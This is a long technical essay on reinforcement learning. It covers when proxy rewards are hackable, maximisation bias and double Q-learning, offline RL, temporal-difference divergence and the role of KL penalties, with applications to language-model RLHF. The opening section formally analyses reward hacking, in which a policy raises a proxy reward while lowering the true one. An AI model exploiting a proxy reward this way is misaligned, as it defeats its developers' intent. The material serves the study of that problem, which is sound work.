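The strictest requirement for a proxy is that raising it never lowers the true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Adding the bedroom to the proxy makes it unhackable, as long as the robot's policy is deterministic.

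If the robot may choose at random, the second proxy fails as well. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 60% and cleans nothing else, while another cleans the attic with probability 50% and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy reward is higher for the first policy, 0.6 to 0.5, but the true reward is higher for the second, 1.5 to 0.6. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all policies that may act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. This is because a policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. Unless two such functions increase in exactly the same direction, one rises and the other falls in some direction.

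Language models sample their outputs, so a reward model meets this standard only if it equals the true reward, up to scale and a constant for each prompt. A KL limit doesn't usually change that, because the theorem applies to any set of policies that contains a small region around some policy, and the policies within a fixed divergence of the reference usually form such a set. However, Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even when the losses are tiny or arise only under policies that training would never reach, so a hackable proxy may not lead to any hacking in practice.

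Developers could instead ask only that the final policy be good. When each prompt gets a single response, the best policy without a penalty depends only on which response has the highest score. A reward model that ranked all possible responses correctly would therefore be enough, even if the distances between its scores were badly wrong. In that case a KL penalty could do harm, since the penalised solution depends on those distances. Zhang and colleagues raised scores to the 8th power, which leaves the order of every pair unchanged. Accuracy on any test set of comparisons therefore stays the same, as does the best policy without a penalty, but KL-penalised training behaved very differently. So test-set accuracy, already a poor guide to whether a penalty is necessary, is also a poor guide to whether one will work.

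A more practical requirement is that the loss be small. If the reward model's error is at most ε on every response the policy can produce, the loss is at most 2ε, as the previous section showed, so a small enough ε makes a KL penalty unnecessary as protection against reward errors. The results on data suggest that developers won't reach this accuracy with a fixed set of comparisons from the reference policy, and that fresh comparisons during training bring them closer. But they don't strictly need accuracy everywhere, because large errors do no lasting harm if they are light-tailed and unrelated to quality. Even a small average error, however, can ruin a policy if it is concentrated on bad responses that score highly. The most direct way to check for such responses is to optimise a policy hard against the reward model without a penalty and have people judge its responses.

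## Overestimated values when the reward is correct

Even when every reward is correct, a learned value function can predict far more reward than the program will ever get. The usual cause is maximisation bias, the upward error from treating the largest of several noisy estimates as the largest true value. A better reward model can't remove this bias when the errors are in the value estimates. The need to constrain the policy to correct it depends mostly on whether the program can try the actions whose values it overestimates.

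### Why the largest estimate is too high

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two averages 0.5, because it is +1 in three of the four possible cases and −1 only when both errors are negative. With ten actions worth 0 and independent errors from a standard normal distribution, the largest estimate averages about 1.54, and with a hundred it averages about 2.51. A program that picks the action with the highest estimate therefore picks the one with the most positive error, and on average it overestimates that action's value.

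This is also called the optimiser's curse, a term that *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) uses interchangeably with maximisation bias. *Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, 2010) relates this bias to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Values can be overestimated even when the errors aren't random. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) prove that if the errors for m equally good actions cancel out exactly, the largest estimate is still too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where C is the mean squared error. For ten actions and C = 1, this minimum is 1/3. They also fitted polynomials to exact values at a few states, using a different set of states for each of ten actions. The largest of the ten fitted values was above the true value almost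 everywhere. A more flexible polynomial matched all the sampled points but overestimated more between them, so a bigger network would not necessarily help.

### How bootstrapping feeds the error back

Q-learning, a standard algorithm from 1989, learns an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves Q(s, a) towards the target r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. Taking the maximum introduces the bias, and bootstrapping passes it back to earlier states.

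Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much one update can add. They assumed that the n actions in the next state are equally good and that their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. The largest of n such errors averages ε(n − 1)/(n + 1), so the target is too high by

γ·ε·(n − 1)/(n + 1).

This is the most that one update can add on average under the assumed noise model. If one action is so much better than the others that its error range doesn't overlap with theirs, the bias is zero.

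With ten actions, ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, one update adds 0.81. Now suppose that all ten actions lead back to the same state with a reward of 0, so the true value is 0, and that every round of updates fits its targets with fresh errors of the same size. The largest estimate has an average, B, of 0.82 after the first round. Each later round multiplies B by 0.99, and taking the maximum adds another 0.82. B reaches about 8 after ten rounds and 52 after a hundred, and levels off at 0.82/(1 − 0.99), or about 82, even though every reward was 0 and no fit missed its target by more than 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, B would level off at about 8.

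An equal error on every action does no harm because the ranking stays the same, but in practice the errors are uneven, and small ones can matter. Thrun and Schwartz studied tasks where the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. At a discount factor of 0.99, a state one step further from the goal is worth only 1% less, so a slight overestimate can reverse the order of two states. In their worst-case analysis, learning a 60-step path with five possible actions requires errors below 0.0094, whatever the discount factor. They also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Even with the best of six ways of representing the values, learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. With one of the less successful methods, the learned values often exceeded the correct ones by 10 or more, although no correct value could be above 1.

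Van Hasselt's best-known illustration is roulette. The program can place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away with nothing, which is the best choice. After 100,000 rounds of updates with γ = 0.95, Q-learning valued each bet at $22.63 to $22.67. A learning rate that fell more slowly brought this down to about $9.60. The rewards are random but correct, since each is what the wheel paid. When Q-learning stores every value in a table, it reaches the right answer in the limit, but 100,000 rounds were far too few.

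### Selecting with one estimate and evaluating with another

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed as a remedy, keeps two sets of estimates, Q_A and Q_B, and randomly picks one to update at each step, so the two learn from different experience. To update Q_A, the algorithm finds the action a* with the highest Q_A in the next state but takes its value from Q_B, so the target is r + γ·Q_B(s′, a*). In the ten-action example, the highest Q_A is still 1.54 too high on average, but Q_B's errors are unrelated to Q_A's, so its estimate of the same action averages 0, which is correct. In roulette, double Q-learning approached the right values much faster than Q-learning.

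A standard textbook example shows the effect on behaviour. From the starting state, going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left also gives 0 but leads to a second state with many actions, each of which ends the episode with a reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and variance 1. Going left is therefore always a mistake. But after a few tries some of those actions have given high rewards by chance, so the largest estimate in the second state is positive and going left looks better than going right. The program chooses at random 10% of the time, so even the best policy goes left in 5% of episodes on average. Q-learning goes left most of the time at first, and even after long training it does so about 5 percentage points more often than that, while Double Q-learning is almost unaffected.

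The double estimate, however, can be too low on average. Suppose one action is worth 1, another is worth 0, and all estimates have standard normal errors. Q_A ranks the worse action first 24% of the time. Q_B then values that action at 0 on average, so the double estimate averages 0.76 when the true maximum is 1. An ordinary maximum would average 1.20. Van Hasselt proves that the double estimate never exceeds the true maximum on average, and that it falls below it whenever an inferior action might be selected.

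Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, measured both errors in three small tasks. The gridworld has random step rewards of −12 or +10. In CartPole, the program balances a pole on a cart and gets a reward of exactly 1 for every step the pole stays up.

| Task | Correct starting value | Error of Q-learning | Error of double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
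| Gridworld | 0.36 | +14.43 | −7.22 |
| Blackjack | −0.045 | +0.008 | −0.080 |
| CartPole (neural network) | 181 | +1,459 | −132 |

In blackjack, underestimation made double Q-learning too cautious about drawing another card, and it earned less than versions of Q-learning that slightly overestimated. In CartPole, Q-learning's estimate was about nine times too high, but its policy still balanced the pole about as well as the others. Lowering the discount factor from 0.999 to 0.97 cut the error to 3.5 on a correct value of about 34, with no loss of performance. This fix is simple, but a lower discount factor, like a KL penalty, changes which policy is best. Wagenbach and Sabatelli warn that in the gridworld, too low a discount factor might stop the program from learning the best route.

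Whether overestimation is harmful depends on where it occurs. In *Maxmin Q-learning*, Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) changed the left-or-right example so that the second state had eight actions with an adjustable average reward. When the average was −0.1, double Q-learning found the best policy fastest. When it was +0.1, going left was correct, and Q-learning was fastest because its inflated estimates led it to explore left, while double Q-learning settled on a worse policy.

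*On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that underestimation can also be self-fulfilling, using an example with two states and γ = 0.99. In the first state, the program can stay for a reward of 1.1 or leave for a reward of 1. In the second state, it gets 1 per step for ever. Always staying is worth 110 and leaving is worth 100. Suppose the estimates have errors of up to 1 either way. These errors are too small to hide a gap of 10, but if the current value of the first state is only 100.16, staying appears to be worth just 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16 = 100.26, and the errors make the program leave 38% of the time. Weighted by how often the program chooses each action, the values 100.26 and 100 average to 100.16 again, so on average the next update changes nothing. The same happens at 101.16. Learning can stall near these values even though every reward is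 exact. Ren and colleagues show that a later variant, clipped double Q-learning, has the same weakness, but they leave the question open for ordinary Q-learning.

### From tables to neural networks

The deep Q-network (DQN) is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network to learn to play Atari games from screen images. It already uses an older copy of the network to keep its training targets stable. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver used this copy as the second estimator. Their Double DQN selects an action with the current network and evaluates it with the older copy. They kept DQN's settings to isolate the effect of changing the target.

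DQN overestimated its values in all 49 games tested. On a scale where random play scores 0% and human play scores 100%, switching to Double DQN's target raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% and the mean from 241% to 330%. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell just as its value estimates rose sharply, and Double DQN was much more stable. This is good evidence that overestimation was hurting the policies, because the rewards came from the games and the methods differed only in the target. In Pong, though, DQN played optimally while slightly overestimating its score.

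In robot control, actions are often continuous quantities such as joint torques, so a program can't list them all and pick the one with the highest value. Actor-critic methods train a policy, the actor, to produce actions that have high values according to a learned value function, the critic. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) shows that this leads to overestimation, just as taking a maximum does, because the actor moves towards actions whose values the critic overestimates. Double DQN's remedy hardly helped, because the policy changed so slowly that the current and older networks made nearly the same errors.

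They proposed clipped double Q-learning instead, which trains two critics and uses the smaller of their two values in the target. This tends to underestimate values, which they consider far preferable to overestimating them. Training pushes the actor towards overrated actions, so their errors spread through the updates. It pushes the actor away from underrated actions, so those errors spread less. Taking the smaller value also favours states where the critics' errors vary less. Their full algorithm, TD3, updates the policy less often than the critics and smooths the target over similar actions. It beat the existing methods on all seven control tasks they tried.

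Lan and colleagues generalise the idea by keeping N estimates of each action's value and choosing the action whose lowest estimate is highest. If all the actions are equally good and the errors are uniformly distributed between −τ and τ, their formula gives the following biases for ten actions, before discounting.

| Number of estimates N | Average bias, as a multiple of τ |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Q-learning) | +0.82 |
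| 2 | +0.46 |
| 3 | +0.19 |
| 4 | 0.00 |
| 8 | −0.40 |

Four estimates cancel the bias almost exactly for ten actions, but two estimates are about right for two actions. The number of nearly equal actions changes from state to state, so no single N works everywhere. Splitting the same data among more estimates also makes each one noisier. With double Q-learning, at least, this extra noise seems avoidable in the long run. Weng, He and colleagues (2020) prove in *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* that, under their conditions, double Q-learning has the same long-run error as Q-learning if its learning rate is doubled and its two estimates are averaged.

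Nagarajan and colleagues returned to van Hasselt's original design and trained two value functions, each providing targets for the other. On 57 Atari games, their method scored higher than Double DQN in 47 and overestimated less in 42. Its average score over the middle half of results was 31% higher. Double DQN uses a delayed copy of its first network as its second, so it still overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge.

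Removing more of the bias did not keep improving the scores. When the two value functions had entirely separate networks, they often underestimated values, and the advantage over Double DQN fell to 23%. Also giving each network its own store of experience lowered the estimates further and substantially hurt performance. Sharing layers makes the two estimates' errors more alike, which brings back some bias, but it also seems to help the network learn.

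These algorithms change how the program computes a target, rather than penalising the policy for moving away from a reference policy. Constraining the policy would also reduce maximisation bias, since a policy that favours the top-rated action less strongly is less affected by errors in the ratings. In the ten-action example, taking the top-rated action half the time and a random action otherwise would cut the average overestimate from 1.54 to 0.77. But if one action really were better than the rest, this policy would also give up nearly half the benefit of choosing it. A second estimate removes the bias with a much smaller loss.

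Some methods both correct the value estimates and limit how far the policy moves. *Error Controlled Actor-Critic* (2021) derives an upper bound on the error of the value function and finds that limiting the KL divergence between consecutive policies reduces it. The method adds such a limit to clipped double Q-learning. This limit is a trust region, which restricts the size of each update, so even here the value errors give no reason to stay near the starting policy.

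### When the program can't collect new data

In all these examples, the program can correct its mistakes by acting. If it overrates an action, it tries the action, gets a lower reward than it estimated and lowers the estimate. Offline reinforcement learning removes this safeguard, because the program learns from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or a log of a robot's movements, and cannot act until training is over.

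Suppose the rewards in the records are all correct, but the records cover only one dose of a drug. That dose is worth 10, and the program estimates its value accurately. Nine other doses are worth 5 each, but they don't appear in the records, so the network's estimates of their values have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the nine estimates averages about 12.4. In 79% of cases at least one exceeds 10, and the program then recommends a dose that is half as good as the usual one. More records from the same doctors wouldn't help, because they would contain the same dose.

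Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error. They tested it with DDPG, a standard actor-critic method, on a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. One agent controlled the robot and learned from the data it gathered. A second agent learned from the same data at the same time but never controlled the robot. The second agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable while the first agent's were steady. Both agents used the same algorithm and rewards, so the difference came from the second agent's inability to try the actions it favoured.

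Better data did not solve the problem. When trained on a million steps from an expert, DDPG quickly began to choose actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. With a million steps from a much more exploratory agent, it again performed worse than the agent that had produced the data.

Their solution, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), constrains the policy. A generative model learns which actions the data contain in each situation and proposes similar ones. A second network can adjust these slightly, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimated value. BCQ also trains two value functions and gives extra weight to the lower estimate. In the robot tasks, it learned successfully from fixed data, including expert demonstrations and imperfect data. For a simplified version in finite, deterministic environments, Fujimoto and colleagues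 prove that the learned policy is at least as good as the one that produced the data, starting from any state in the data.

Such a constraint prevents disasters more reliably than it produces improvements. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compared methods on data from a single policy. The standard off-policy algorithms did poorly, and the algorithms designed for fixed data did no better than the policy that had gathered the data. In the drug example, a constrained program would keep the usual dose and get 10 instead of 5, but it would miss an untried dose worth 20.

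Researchers have restricted the policy to the data in different ways. BEAR, from Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), lets the policy choose any action in the data, however rare, and tries to exclude only the rest. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019) put several such methods into one framework, BRAC, which penalises divergence from the policy that produced the data. The penalty can be applied in the value targets or only when training the policy. They found that simple versions did about as well as more elaborate ones.

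In a language task, this constraint is the familiar KL penalty. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on a fixed set of conversations with people. They treated each word as an action and learned its value by Q-learning, with a penalty on KL divergence from a pretrained language model. Maximisation bias can be large with some 20,000 words to choose from, since the largest of 20,000 independent standard normal errors averages about 4. In live conversations, people rated the KL-controlled chatbots above ones trained with earlier offline methods. But the experiment can't isolate the effect on value errors, because the rewards were rough signals such as the sentiment of a person's replies, and the penalty also kept the language fluent.

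Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2020, constrains the value function instead of the policy. While fitting the values, it lowers the estimates for actions that the current policy favours and raises those for actions in the data. This reduces the estimated value of actions that look good without supporting data, so the policy needs no separate penalty. On several benchmarks, the method often earned two to five times as much reward as earlier offline methods. Training without new data therefore still needs a safeguard against unreliable value estimates for actions absent from the data, but that safeguard need not be a penalty on the policy.

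A later finding makes these successes harder to interpret. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline algorithms with deliberately wrong rewards, such as zero for everything or the negative of the true reward. On many standard datasets, the resulting policies still performed well. The researchers attribute this to the algorithms' pessimism about unfamiliar actions, which favours policies that stay in situations the data cover. For example, if most of the data come from a robot that stays upright, a policy that stays in familiar situations will keep the robot upright, whatever the reward is.

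Good results under such a constraint are therefore weak evidence that either the reward or the values are right. The data contain information about what the designers want, and the constraint passes that information to the policy. A KL penalty towards a competent language model can do the same, so if adding the penalty improves results, we still can't tell whether it corrected an error in the reward or in the values. Telling these apart requires a test with a reward known to be correct, such as the hopping robot's.

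### When the reward model is the value estimate

In RLHF on single questions, the whole response is one action, so its value is its reward, Q(x, y) = r(x, y), and the reward model is also the value estimate. Maximisation bias and the effects of reward-model error are then the same thing. If ten responses are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent and standard normal, the highest score is too high by 1.54 on average. Gao and colleagues describe this selection on noise in language models.

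Optimising against a frozen reward model is also like offline learning. Responses that nobody has compared are like doses missing from the records, and nothing corrects the reward model if it overrates them. Ziegler and colleagues collected new comparisons during training, which could correct such errors, just as acting can correct an agent's estimates. The KL penalty corresponds to a constraint that keeps the policy close to the data, because the comparisons typically cover responses from the reference policy.

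In this setting a perfect reward model removes both problems, because its scores contain no error to select on and the response with the highest score is the best one. A reward model that is only right on average would not be enough, since each of the ten estimates in the first example was also right on average.

This equivalence ends when training has many steps and bootstraps a learned value function. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger show that such a function does not estimate the sum of future rewards r. If each update leaves a fitting error δ, then their derivation gives

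Q(s, a) = E[ Σ γ^i·(r_i − δ_i) ],

where the sum runs over all later steps i. To the policy, the fitting errors look like extra rewards. Optimising Q therefore resembles optimising a misspecified reward, even when every r is exact. A perfect reward model corrects r and leaves δ in place.

This problem could arise in a language model if its developers treated each token as an action and trained the model by Q-learning. Suppose a response has 200 tokens, the final reward is 0 or 1, and at each token ten continuations are equally good. If the value estimates are wrong by at most 0.01 either way, taking the maximum adds about 0.008 per token. Without discounting, the estimate at the first token is about 1.6 too high, which is more than the whole range of the reward. GRPO avoids this because it has no learned value function.

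## Unstable temporal-difference learning

Value estimates can go wrong even when a program has only one action available and so never picks the highest of several noisy estimates. Temporal-difference learning moves one estimate towards a target built from another, and sometimes the same update moves the target by more than it moves the estimate. The estimates can then grow without limit, even when every reward is correct and the data contain no noise.

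### Divergence when every reward is zero

In a simple example, one state always leads to a second, and every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The program has one adjustable number, θ, and estimates the first state's value as θ and the second's as 2θ. Setting θ to 0 would make both estimates exactly right.

Suppose θ starts at 1 and the program learns only from moves out of the first state. The target for that state is the reward, 0, plus γ·2θ. With a learning rate of α, each update is

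θ ← θ + α(2γθ − θ) = θ·(1 + α(2γ − 1)).

At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, every update multiplies θ by 1.098. The first update raises the first state's estimate from 1 to 1.098, towards a target of 1.98. But it also raises the second state's estimate from 2 to 2.196, which moves the target to 2.17, so the first state's estimate ends up further from its target. After 100 updates, θ is about 11,500. A smaller learning rate only slows the growth, since the multiplier is above 1 whenever γ is above one half.

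### The three ingredients

Such failures come from combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the deadly triad in their textbook. Function approximation means computing many values from shared parameters, as a neural network does, so correcting one value changes others. The data in the example are off-policy because they leave out moves from the second state, even though the policy visits that state.

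Removing any one ingredient stops the growth. If the program stored the two values separately, the first would converge to 1.98, which is wrong but finite. If it used the total reward that followed as its target, the target would be 0 and each update would multiply θ by 0.9. If it also learned from the second state, and that state ended the episode with a reward of 0, the update there would be θ ← θ + 2α(0 − 2θ), or 0.6θ, because the estimate is 2θ and changes by two for every unit of θ. One update from each state would then multiply θ by 1.098 × 0.6, or about 0.66.

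Learning can diverge even when it covers every state, if it doesn't sample them in the proportions the policy visits them. Suppose the second state leads back to itself instead of ending the episode. The policy then spends most of its time there, so learning from both states equally often is still off-policy, and θ grows whenever γ is above 5/6.

Leemon Baird published a larger example in 1995, which researchers still use to test off-policy algorithms (Yao, 2023, *Baird Counterexample is Solved*). The usual textbook version has seven states, two actions and eight weights. One action leads to the seventh state and the other to one of the remaining six at random. The policy that gathers the data chooses the second action six times out of seven, while the program evaluates a policy that always chooses the first. Every reward is 0 and the weights can represent the true values exactly, but the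 weights grow without limit.

*Off-policy methods with approximation*, a set of Stanford University lecture slides, gives the rule that any two of the three ingredients are safe together but all three may not be. The rule is reliable when the value estimate is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features of the state.

### Why on-policy data helps

In *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that temporal-difference learning with linear estimates converges with probability 1 if the data come from one long run of the policy and the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule.

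On-policy data helps because, over a long run, the next states have the same distribution as the current states, so the average squared value is the same for both. When rewards are 0, the targets are the next states' values multiplied by γ, which makes them smaller than the estimates on average. When the two-state program learns only from the first state, the squared value is θ² for the current state and 4θ² for the next, and the discount is far too weak to make the target smaller than the estimate.

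Temporal-difference learning can converge to inaccurate value estimates. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy show that the final error is at most (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) times the smallest error that any choice of weights could achieve. The parameter λ controls how much the algorithm bootstraps. At λ = 0 it bootstraps after every step, and at λ = 1 it uses only the rewards that followed. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 100 for λ = 0, about 11 for λ = 0.9 and 1 for λ = 1.

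The two-state example also comes from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. They proved that for any sampling distribution other than the policy's own, however close, the algorithm diverges on some problem with some set of features. They also constructed a nonlinear function for which even on-policy learning diverges, though they called it somewhat contrived and left open whether an ordinary neural network could behave this way. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, also warns that on-policy training can diverge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) still lists as a weakness of the field that it lacks global convergence guarantees for methods that don't store values in a table.

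These results assume a fixed policy, but in practice the policy changes as the values do. Gordon shows in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that the weights of SARSA(0), an on-policy relative of Q-learning whose policy changes in this way, may oscillate for ever but cannot leave a bounded region.

### How often it happens in deep Q-learning

The Atari program DQN works even though it combines all three ingredients. It uses a neural network, bootstraps after one step and learns from up to a million stored transitions, which older versions of the policy produced. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) trained 336 variants of DQN on each of 57 games to find out when the combination causes trouble. They ran every variant three times, for about 20 million frames.

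The researchers limited each reward to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. They called it soft divergence when an estimate rose above 100 or fell below −100. This is a lenient test, since most achievable values are far below 100.

No run's estimates went to infinity. Many quickly passed a million but typically fell back below 100 later. The same thing happens in the two-state example if the program gets a second adjustable number, u, and estimates the values as θ(1 + u) and θ(2 + u). The estimates shoot up, then settle at the correct value of 0.

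Soft divergence was still common, affecting 61% of runs with ordinary Q-learning. The next table shows how three choices changed that rate.

| Change to ordinary Q-learning | Soft divergence before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping after ten steps instead of one | 94% | 21% |
| Replaying transitions with large errors more often, instead of uniformly | 52% | 77% |
| Using a larger network instead of a small one | 53% | 67% |

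Replaying some transitions more often makes the data more off-policy, so the increase fits the theory. The network result surprised the researchers, who had expected a larger network to behave more like a table. Larger networks nevertheless earned the best game scores.

The experiment also helps to separate this instability from maximisation bias. One variant chose the next action with a delayed copy of the network but took its value from the current network. This reduces maximisation bias without slowing the feedback from each update into the next target, and soft divergence occurred in 33% of runs. Double Q-learning, which takes the value from the delayed copy, addresses both problems, and its rate was about 10%. Maximisation bias therefore accounts for part of the 61%, but feedback through the targets also contributes. Even with double Q-learning, heavier replay of large errors raised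 the rate from 2% to 23%.

Runs with impossible values tended to play worse. Some Q-learning runs had values around 1,000 and still played reasonably well, probably because the order of the actions was roughly right. The link between impossible values and worse play is only a correlation across settings, and one-step bootstrapping may slow learning for other reasons. Reward errors cannot explain the impossible values, because the limit of 100 follows from the rewards used in training.

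### Remedies that change the value function

The delayed copy in these experiments is a target network, which the algorithm refreshes only occasionally. In the two-state example, if the copy holds θ = 1, the target stays at 1.98 and the estimate settles there. The next refresh raises the target to 3.92, so θ still nearly doubles with each refresh. With a refresh every 100 updates, the first 100 updates multiply θ by about 2 instead of 11,500, but the growth continues. Van Hasselt and colleagues make the same point about this example, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) also argues that target networks do not resolve the problem.

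Waiting longer before bootstrapping can resolve this instability. If the second state leads back to itself, the target after n steps is γⁿ·2θ, which is smaller than θ once γⁿ is below one half. At γ = 0.99, that takes 69 steps. *Analysis of Off-Policy n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) shows more generally that a large enough n works for linear estimates. However, longer returns are noisier, and when the data come from another policy, these returns include rewards for choices that the current policy wouldn't make.

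Gradient-based methods change the update itself. An ordinary temporal-difference update moves the estimate towards the target but ignores the target's own dependence on θ. Gradient descent on the squared gap (2γθ − θ)² accounts for that dependence, and each step multiplies θ by 1 − α(2γ − 1)², or about 0.90. When the next state is random, this simple version is biased, because the squared gap from one sampled next state includes the variance of the target. Gradient temporal-difference methods avoid the bias by learning a second set of weights. Yao credits them with solving the divergence on Baird's example, though early versions converged slowly there. As of 2018, researchers had mostly not extended these methods to neural networks, according to van Hasselt and colleagues.

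Regularisation can also stop the divergence. If each update also pulls θ towards zero by αηθ, the growth stops once η exceeds 2γ − 1, which is 0.98 here. The pull does no harm in this example because the true θ is 0. For other problems, *Analysis of Off-Policy n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* notes that such methods converge to a biased solution. A correct reward does not make this regulariser redundant, but the regulariser acts on the value function's parameters and does not constrain the policy.

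### What a penalty on the policy could do

The two-state example has a single action, so there is only one possible policy. Its entropy and its KL divergence from any reference policy are both 0, so adding a KL penalty or an entropy bonus would leave the growth of θ unchanged. The example proves that correct rewards are not enough for stable learning, but it does not support the claim that a KL penalty would make learning stable.

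With more actions, an entropy bonus with a weight of 1 replaces the maximum in the Q-learning target with a smoothed version, log Σ exp(Q). Kang proves that, with exact updates to a table, each round multiplies the error by at most γ. Ordinary Q-learning has the same guarantee, so the smoothing doesn't strengthen it.

Baird's example is more favourable to a penalty. Its estimates diverge because the policy being evaluated differs from the one that gathered the data, and with on-policy data they would converge. A penalty that keeps the two policies close therefore reduces this mismatch, which is one of the three ingredients of the instability. But since Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's counterexamples cover any mismatch, no fixed amount of closeness is safe for every problem. The penalty's reference also has to be the policy that produced the data, which may be quite different from the model that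 training began with.

### Value errors that average out

*Leverage the Average* (Vieillard et al., 2020) provides the best evidence that a KL penalty helps value learning. It studies a penalty on divergence from the previous policy. In round k, the program starts with a policy π_k and action values q_k. It picks the next policy to maximise the expected q_k minus η·KL(π‖π_k), then uses that policy to compute new values by bootstrapping. This computation adds some error each round, but the rewards are exact.

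The solution has the same form as in RLHF, with the previous policy as the reference, so π_{k+1} is proportional to π_k·exp(q_k/η). If the first policy chooses uniformly, applying this repeatedly gives

π_{k+1} ∝ exp((q_0 + q_1 + … + q_k)/η).

The policy therefore depends on the average of all the value estimates so far, so an overestimate in one round can cancel an underestimate in another. Without the penalty, the policy follows the latest estimate, including all of its error.

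Vieillard and colleagues turn this into a bound on how far the final policy's value can fall short of the optimum. Write ε_j for the errors made in round j and ‖ε_j‖ for the largest of them over all states and actions. The two bounds are

without the penalty: (2γ/(1 − γ)²) · (1 − γ)·Σ_j γ^(k−j)·‖ε_j‖, plus a term that shrinks like γ^k;

with the penalty: (2/(1 − γ)) · ‖(1/k)·Σ_j ε_j‖, plus a term that shrinks like 1/k.

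The first bound adds up the sizes of the errors, so positive and negative errors cannot cancel. The second lets them cancel because it adds the errors before taking the size of the total. It also contains 1/(1 − γ) where the first has 1/(1 − γ)². According to Vieillard and colleagues, no earlier bound had combined these two advantages.

Suppose γ = 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and every error has size 0.01. If we ignore the terms that shrink, the bound without the penalty is 198, which guarantees nothing because no value can exceed 100. With the penalty, the bound is 2, even if all the errors have the same sign. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, averaging over 10,000 rounds reduces them about a hundredfold, and the bound falls to roughly 0.02.

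The penalty slows early progress, at least in the bounds. With the penalty, the bound's shrinking term after k rounds is about 4v/((1 − γ)k), where v is the largest possible value. In this example the term is about 40,000/k, which takes 20,000 rounds to fall to 2. Without the penalty, the corresponding term falls to 2 in fewer than 1,000 rounds.

The bounds also take the errors as given, but in the two-state example the errors grow with θ, and averaging growing errors doesn't make them small. The theory assumes that the program can compute the penalised policy exactly. That would require storing every past value function, and a neural network can only approximate their sum. *StaQ* (2025) addresses this by storing a limited number of past value functions.

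*StaQ* also analyses combining an entropy bonus with the KL penalty. The policy then depends on a weighted average in which older estimates gradually fade, and a stronger KL penalty makes them fade more slowly. Averaging independent errors cuts their typical size to about 7% of a single round's if each round multiplies the old weights by 0.99, and to about 58% if it multiplies them by 0.5. The analysis does not guarantee that errors will cancel, because those that repeat from round to round remain.

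None of this supports a penalty towards a fixed starting model. With a fixed reference, the solution in every round is proportional to π_ref·exp(q_k/β), which contains only the latest value estimate, so errors in the estimates don't average out across rounds. The moving penalty, like a trust region, doesn't limit how far the policy can eventually move from the starting model. As the sum of the estimates grows, the policy concentrates on the actions with the highest average estimated value, even if the starting model rarely chose them.

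### How much of this applies to language models

Neither this instability nor its remedy carries over directly to most current language-model training. GRPO and many variants of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, have no learned value function, so the feedback loop of the two-state example cannot arise, though old samples can still cause other problems. A moving KL penalty may still average out noise between batches, but any method that takes small steps does some of this.

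PPO usually keeps a critic, which often bootstraps more than one might expect. PPO typically uses the same parameter λ as Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. If λ = 0.95 and a 200-token response gets its only reward at the end, that reward has a weight of 0.95^199, or about 0.00004, in the target for the first token. Nearly everything else in that target comes from the critic's own estimates. PPO's data are close to on-policy, which makes runaway growth less likely, but the critic can still learn poorly.

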